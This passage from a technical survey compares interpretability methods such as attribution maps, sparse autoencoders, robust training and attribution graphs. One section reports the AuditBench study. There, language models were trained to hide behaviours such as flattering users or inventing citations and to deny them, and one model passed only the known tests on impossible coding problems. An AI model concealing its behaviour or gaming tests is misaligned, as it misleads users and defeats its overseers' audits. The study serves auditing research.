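Attribution methods can still give false alarms. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs with a watermark on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, on half of each, or on none. Only the first set of networks could use the watermark as a clue, and their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where it was equally common for both animals. Yet five attribution methods highlighted the watermark for all three sets of networks. Whether the image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the maps highlighted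 that area, while the watermark's role in training explained at most 3%.

Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly reflect how conspicuous something is. The maps may not be entirely wrong, however. The networks trained without watermarks also did worse on the first kind of test image, with an AUC of 0.85 instead of 0.90, so the watermark probably did affect their outputs. But the maps did not show which networks had learned to use the watermark as a clue.

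Pooling many explanations can make a repeated pattern easier to notice. In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025), pooled maps clearly revealed a watermark once it appeared in at least 15% of the zebra pictures used for training. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026), Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes used language models to describe the sounds behind many decisions, and found a classifier that relied on laughter to detect applause. Users don't have to name the fault in advance with either method, but they still need examples that contain it.

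### The missing test of training-time methods

Researchers could test training-time methods in the same way by training two networks on the same faulty data, one with a training penalty or sparsity limit, and asking people to find the fault in each. They would first have to check that both networks had learned the fault equally well. Otherwise the method might seem to hide a fault that it had prevented.

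No published study appears to have run this test. Ross and colleagues planted grey squares in images of digits, but they marked the squares themselves, so nobody had to find them. The closest study is Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*. They kept a trained network's features and refitted only its last layer, with the penalty

λ[(1 − α)·½‖β‖² + α‖β‖₁]

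where β is the list of weights in that layer and α sets the balance between squared and absolute weights. On ImageNet, the new layer needed only 20 to 30 features per class instead of 2,048, and accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2%.

To see whether this helped people, Wong and colleagues showed them five features that a network used for an unnamed class and asked them which of three photographs the network would score highest for that class. People chose correctly 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the ordinary one, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

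The sparse layer also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. Developers had retrained a language model to stop treating mentions of religions and other identity groups as signs of a toxic comment. With the sparse layer, Wong and colleagues saw that the model now treated such words as signs that a comment was harmless. They confirmed this by adding "christianity" to toxic comments, which lowered one comment's score from 0.52 to 0.49 and changed its classification to non-toxic. This is good evidence that readable layers can reveal real faults, but without a full list of the model's faults, we can't tell how many the layer missed.

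Models with named concepts have had a partial test. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), people marked suspicious concepts in two readable image classifiers. The researchers had added some potentially misleading concepts to one classifier's list. People can catch a fault this way only if it appears as a separate concept. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) points out that misleading patterns learned by the concept layer itself stay hidden, like the information about gender behind the "sports" label in Madsen and colleagues' example.

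### Hidden behaviours in language models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have rerun the image benchmark with newer methods. The nearest recent equivalent, *AuditBench*, tests language models. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or flattering users, and trained them not to admit to these behaviours. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right.

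With only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools used another model to write many varied prompts and collect the responses, which raised success to between 52% and 58%. Like image synthesis, these tools search for revealing inputs instead of relying on the user to supply them, but they don't use gradients or read the model's activations.

Tools that read or changed activations helped less. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points. None of these tools was an attribution map or a synthesised input, so the results don't change the ranking of the two classes.

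Sheshadri and colleagues also found that good evidence did not always lead to the right answer. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. A sparse autoencoder pointed to features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

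## Methods that combine the classes or fall outside them

The sparse autoencoders among the AuditBench tools fit none of the three definitions. They do not change the weights or input of the model under study, and they do not score parts of the input. Other methods meet two definitions, or meet one without being designed to.

### Robust training

In *adversarially robust training*, developers train a network on the most damaging small changes to each example instead of on the example itself:

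minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ), with δ no larger than ε

Adversarial training was developed to protect networks against adversarial examples, but it also makes them easier to visualise. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) compared robust and ordinary versions of ResNet-50. They started from one photograph and searched, without an image prior, for an input that gave the same activations in the last hidden layer as a second photograph. The ordinary network's result matched the activations but often still looked like the first photograph, while the robust network's result resembled the second. Activation maximisation without a prior also gave recognisable patterns on the robust network. The same patterns appeared from different starting images and in the test photographs that activated each unit most, so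 they are unlikely to be artefacts of the search.

The two-input network suggests why the gradients become clearer too. At (3, 1) the gradient is (1, 3), so an attacker who can change each input by 0.1 can lower the output by 0.1·(1 + 3) = 0.4. In general, if each input can change by a small amount ε, the attacker can lower the output by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Robust training therefore acts roughly like a penalty on that sum, which favours gradients with a few large entries. For example, the gradient (0, 3.16) is as long as (1, 3), but its sum is 3.16 instead of 4.

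In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained by a method closely related to robust training. As the data and the number of units grow and ε shrinks towards zero, training selects a classifier that minimises this sum plus a measure of complexity among the most accurate classifiers. The theorem doesn't cover deep networks or the values of ε developers normally use, though Lunk and colleagues also found smaller sums in experiments.

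Robust training changes θ and works like a penalty, but it does not meet the definition of training-time regularisation because its developers had a goal other than interpretability. Under that definition, the same training run could fall inside or outside the class depending on why someone ran it. A better test is whether training made the network easier to interpret. Robust training produces clearer pictures, but they describe only the robust network.

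### A sparse stand-in for a dense network

Weight-sparse networks need too much compute to replace dense ones, so Gao and colleagues tried using them to explain existing dense networks. They trained a sparse network alongside a dense one, with a *bridge* before every attention step and every MLP. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense network's activations into the sparse network's, and a decoder that converts them back. The loss penalises conversion errors in both directions. It also penalises differences between the dense network's output and the output of hybrid runs, which cross from one network to the other partway through.

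Matching outputs alone would be a weaker requirement. Where x1 > x2 > 0, the one-unit network gives the same outputs as the two-input network, and its unit equals 2·h1 − h2. But no decoder could recover h1 and h2 from that unit, because its value is 6 at both (3, 1) and (4.5, 0.5), where the middle activations (h1, h2) are (4, 2) and (5, 4).

In one test, Gao and colleagues used a channel in the sparse network that distinguished single from double quotation marks. For a string that opened with a double quote, they set this channel to its single-quote value and passed the change across the bridge to the dense network, which became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar edit, concerning whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both cases were hand-picked and come from a four-layer network, and the researchers call the work preliminary.

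Bridges require training a sparse network, but they leave the weights of the dense network they explain unchanged. They are therefore a training-time method for the sparse network and a post hoc method for the dense one. The three definitions assume a single network.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder converts a layer's activations, h, into feature values, z, and then rebuilds h from z. In one common version,

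z = TopK(W_enc(h − b)), ĥ = W_dec·z + b

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the difference between h and ĥ. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature.

Suppose an autoencoder for the two-input network has features with directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), keeps both, and has b = 0. At (3, 1) the middle activations are (4, 2), which equal 3·(1, 1) + 1·(1, −1). The feature values are therefore 3 and 1, the original inputs, although each unit mixes the two. At (1, 3) the activations are (4, 0), and the feature values are 2 and 2. These differ from the inputs because the autoencoder can represent only the information that remains in the layer.

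In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), raters found features easier to interpret than units in every layer, without knowing which they were looking at, and 16 people from outside the field agreed. They judged each feature or unit from images that strongly activated it, so the ratings don't cover weaker responses.

Once researchers have features, they can aim other methods at them. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the last hidden layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier. Activation maximisation on one feature turned noise into circles and then into something like a golf ball. A variant of Grad-CAM showed which parts of a photograph activated each feature. Flovik then suppressed features permanently by editing the weights of the final layer:

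w′ = w · max(0, 1 − α|c|)

Here c is the weight of each unit in the feature's direction, and α sets the strength of the edit. Suppressing the main "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches almost to zero but hardly affected other classes.

The formula does not use the sign of c, which can make edits less specific than they seem. In the two-input network, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) lead to the same edit. With α = 0.5, both change the output weights from 2 and −1 to 1 and −0.5. Features in a larger layer seldom overlap so completely, but partial overlap could explain some side effects. For example, suppressing a "tower" feature lowered accuracy on petrol pumps and slightly raised it on chain saws. Flovik attributes the rise to a misleading association that the network had learned, but the edit may also have altered units that the "tower" feature shares with other features.

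SALVE uses inversion to visualise a feature, attribution to locate it, and weight edits to control it. The three classes describe these steps well, but they don't cover the autoencoder that makes the steps possible or weight edits that involve no training.

### Probes, dissection, examples and concept vectors

Several older methods also leave the network unchanged and study what it represents. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on a layer's activations to test whether they encode a concept. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. Suppose the output weights of the two-input network were both 1. When x1 > x2 > 0, the output would be 2·x1, so x2 would have no effect. A probe on the middle layer could still recover x2 exactly, as (h1 − h2)/2.

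*Network dissection* measures how well each filter's activity matches a large set of visual concepts that people have labelled in advance. Like activation maximisation, it describes units, but it can find only concepts in that set.

TCAV represents each concept as a direction in a layer's activations, called a *concept vector*. The concept's sensitivity score is how fast the output changes in that direction. At (3, 1) in the two-input network, the output rises by 2 − 1 = 1 for a step along (1, 1) and by 2 + 1 = 3 for a step along (1, −1). These equal the input gradients for x1 and x2, because increasing x1 moves the activations along (1, 1) and increasing x2 moves them along (1, −1). TCAV uses the same calculation as attribution, but it scores a concept instead of a part of the input.

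Searching a dataset for the strongest-activating examples fits the formula for inversion, φ(x) − R(x), if R is zero for every input in the dataset and infinite for all others. It falls outside the definition only because the search finds an existing input instead of making a new one.

### Attribution graphs: building a replacement model

An *attribution graph* shows some of the steps a language model takes to get from one prompt to one output token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the best-known version in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), using an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

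A sparse autoencoder describes activations at one point in a model, but not how the model computes the next set of activations from them. A *transcoder* covers this step by predicting an MLP's output from its input. Ameisen and colleagues used a *cross-layer* transcoder, in which features at one layer help to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

a(k) = JumpReLU(W_enc(k)·x(k))

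ŷ(l) = Σ W_dec(k→l)·a(k), summed over all layers k up to l

Here x(k) is the transformer's running sum at layer k, a(k) is the list of feature activations, and ŷ(l) is the predicted MLP output at layer l. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared prediction error plus a sparsity penalty. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at each token.

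Replacing all the MLP outputs with the predictions gives a *replacement model*, which keeps the original attention steps. For the 18-layer model, the replacement gave the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers had left out prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports 59% for GPT-2 Small, and *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a small model on prompts from a narrow set of tasks. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the test prompts differ so much.

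A replacement that disagrees with the original half the time can't explain a particular answer. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local replacement model* in two further steps:

1. Add an *error term* at each layer, equal to the real MLP output minus the predicted one.
2. Freeze the attention patterns and the model's internal rescaling at their values on this prompt.

The output now matches the original exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match holds only for that input, because the error terms are specific to it.

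### Tracing influence from tokens to an output

The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible output tokens. The edge from node s to node t is

A = aₛ · wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of s, and wₛₜ is how much the input to t rises for each unit of s when no other feature comes between them. This is gradient times input, applied to features. Freezing has made every such connection linear, so a feature's incoming edges explain its input in full, apart from constants such as biases.

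Suppose a transcoder for the two-input network has one feature equal to x1 and another equal to x2, with output weights of 1 and 2.5. At (3, 1) it predicts 3 + 2.5 = 5.5. The real output is 6, so the error term is 0.5, and the edges into y are 3, 2.5 and 0.5. At (1, 3) it predicts 8.5 instead of 8, so the error term is −0.5.

To measure influence over several steps, the researchers take the absolute values of the edge weights and scale them so that those entering each node add up to 1. They multiply these shares along each path and add up the products. If a token supplies 60% of a feature's input and the feature supplies 50% of the output's input, that path counts for 0.3. Keeping only the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output removes roughly nine nodes in ten.

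Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They labelled features by looking at text that activated them, and grouped those with related meanings by hand. In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". The graph also has a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

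They then tested this account in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features from another prompt changed the answer to "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that an internal representation of the state affects the answer. These tests don't show that the graph includes everything that matters. Lindsey and colleagues also got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

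### What the graph leaves unexplained

An error term affects later nodes, but no edges lead into it and nobody can label it. In one case, Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled letters, for malicious software. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal. The *replacement score* measures the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the output through features alone. It was 0.61 in one of Ameisen and colleagues' example graphs, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports about 0.8 for two small models.

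Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph doesn't explain how they formed, and the error terms don't measure this omission. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" by attending to the word that followed "Aunt" before. The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction, but not why the model attended to it. The graph also leaves out inactive features, even when suppressing them allowed the model to answer.

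Small error terms don't guarantee that the replacement works the same way as the original. Suppose the two-input network's training data were only (3, 1) and (1, 3). A transcoder with output weights of 1.25 and 2.25 would predict both outputs, 6 and 8, exactly, even though it has no counterpart to h2 switching off. But raising x2 from 1 to 2 at (3, 1) would raise the real output by 3 and the transcoder's by only 2.25.

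Ameisen and colleagues checked for such differences by switching features off. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. The original model and the local replacement model responded similarly to the same disturbance one layer later, but their responses diverged over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short chains of steps than for long ones.

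Goodfire compared features with a mechanism that earlier research had found in GPT-2 Small. When the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", some of its units promote years later than the starting year. The most influential transcoder feature promoted late years almost regardless of the starting year, and could promote 62 even when the starting year ended in 90. Several features together may still make the right comparison, but the label "greater than" would misdescribe what this one does alone.

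Attribution graphs draw on both training-time regularisation and attribution. A sparsity penalty makes the transcoder readable without changing the original model's weights, and the graph's edges are attribution scores. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) calculates these scores with a form of relevance propagation. Like an attribution map, the graph explains one output on one input, but it scores parts of the computation as well as parts of the input.

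The approach also works for images. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* builds similar graphs from sparse autoencoder features. In one transformer, circuits made of features preserved 94% of a class score by the paper's measure, compared with 61% for circuits made of units.

### Do Shapley scores predict the effect of changing a feature?

Researchers can also score features with Shapley values. In October 2026 Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested this on sparse autoencoder features from one layer of GPT-2 Small. These are simpler than the transcoder features in an attribution graph. The test had three steps:

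1. Train a probe to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the features.
2. Use SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the probe's output, and average the scores over 2,000 reviews.
3. Strengthen each of 116 features in GPT-2 and measure how its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changes.

The table shows the rank correlation between each score and the measured effects. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

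| Score | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| SHAP, small neural network as probe | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients, same network | 0.28* | −0.05 |

SHAP weakly indicated which features mattered but did not usefully indicate whether strengthening one would favour "wonderful" or "awful". For the neural network probe, the attribution methods agreed with one another much better, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, so their agreement is poor evidence that they are right about the language model.

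The failure to predict direction may be due more to averaging than to Shapley values. For a linear probe, a feature's average score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its average activation in the scored reviews and in the baseline reviews. Both sets come from the same collection, so the sign of that difference is largely chance. The probe's weights don't have this problem, and they predicted direction best. Scores for individual sentences also predicted it better than averages did, but their correlations with the direction of the effect were only about 0.1.

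The scores also explain the probe, while the effects were measured in GPT-2. Even a perfect explanation of the probe could fail to predict those effects if GPT-2 used the features differently. Within these limits, the study gives good reason not to use a feature's score to predict what editing the feature will do.

In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences and checked whether the scores identified the features that had changed. The AUC was 0.79 when they added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence, but only 0.52, close to chance, when they deleted a sentence's only emotional word.

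### Two choices instead of three classes

The simplest fix would be to add a fourth class for methods that decompose activations. This would include sparse autoencoders and transcoders but not probes or concept vectors, which don't decompose activations, and attribution graphs would belong to two classes.

Grouping methods by two independent properties, when they act on the network and what they explain, covers more methods than the three classes do. The table groups the main methods this way.

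| What it explains | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| One prediction | layer of named concepts | attribution maps, attribution graphs |
| One unit or feature | filter loss | activation maximisation, strongest-activating examples, network dissection |
| What a layer represents | robust training, as a side effect | representation inversion, linear probes, sparse autoencoders |
| Behaviour over many inputs | tree penalty, weight-sparse training | TCAV, bridges |

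Every cell contains at least one method, so knowing when a method acts isn't enough to tell what it explains. Under this scheme, bridges belong on the right because the dense network has finished training. A project with several steps, such as SALVE, can occupy several cells.

The scheme hides differences in technique. Activation maximisation and strongest-activating examples share a cell, but the first synthesises an image that may show something that never occurs in real data, while the second uses photographs from the dataset. The three class names are still useful for techniques, because each technique has its own characteristic errors, but the two choices should replace the three classes as a classification of the whole field.
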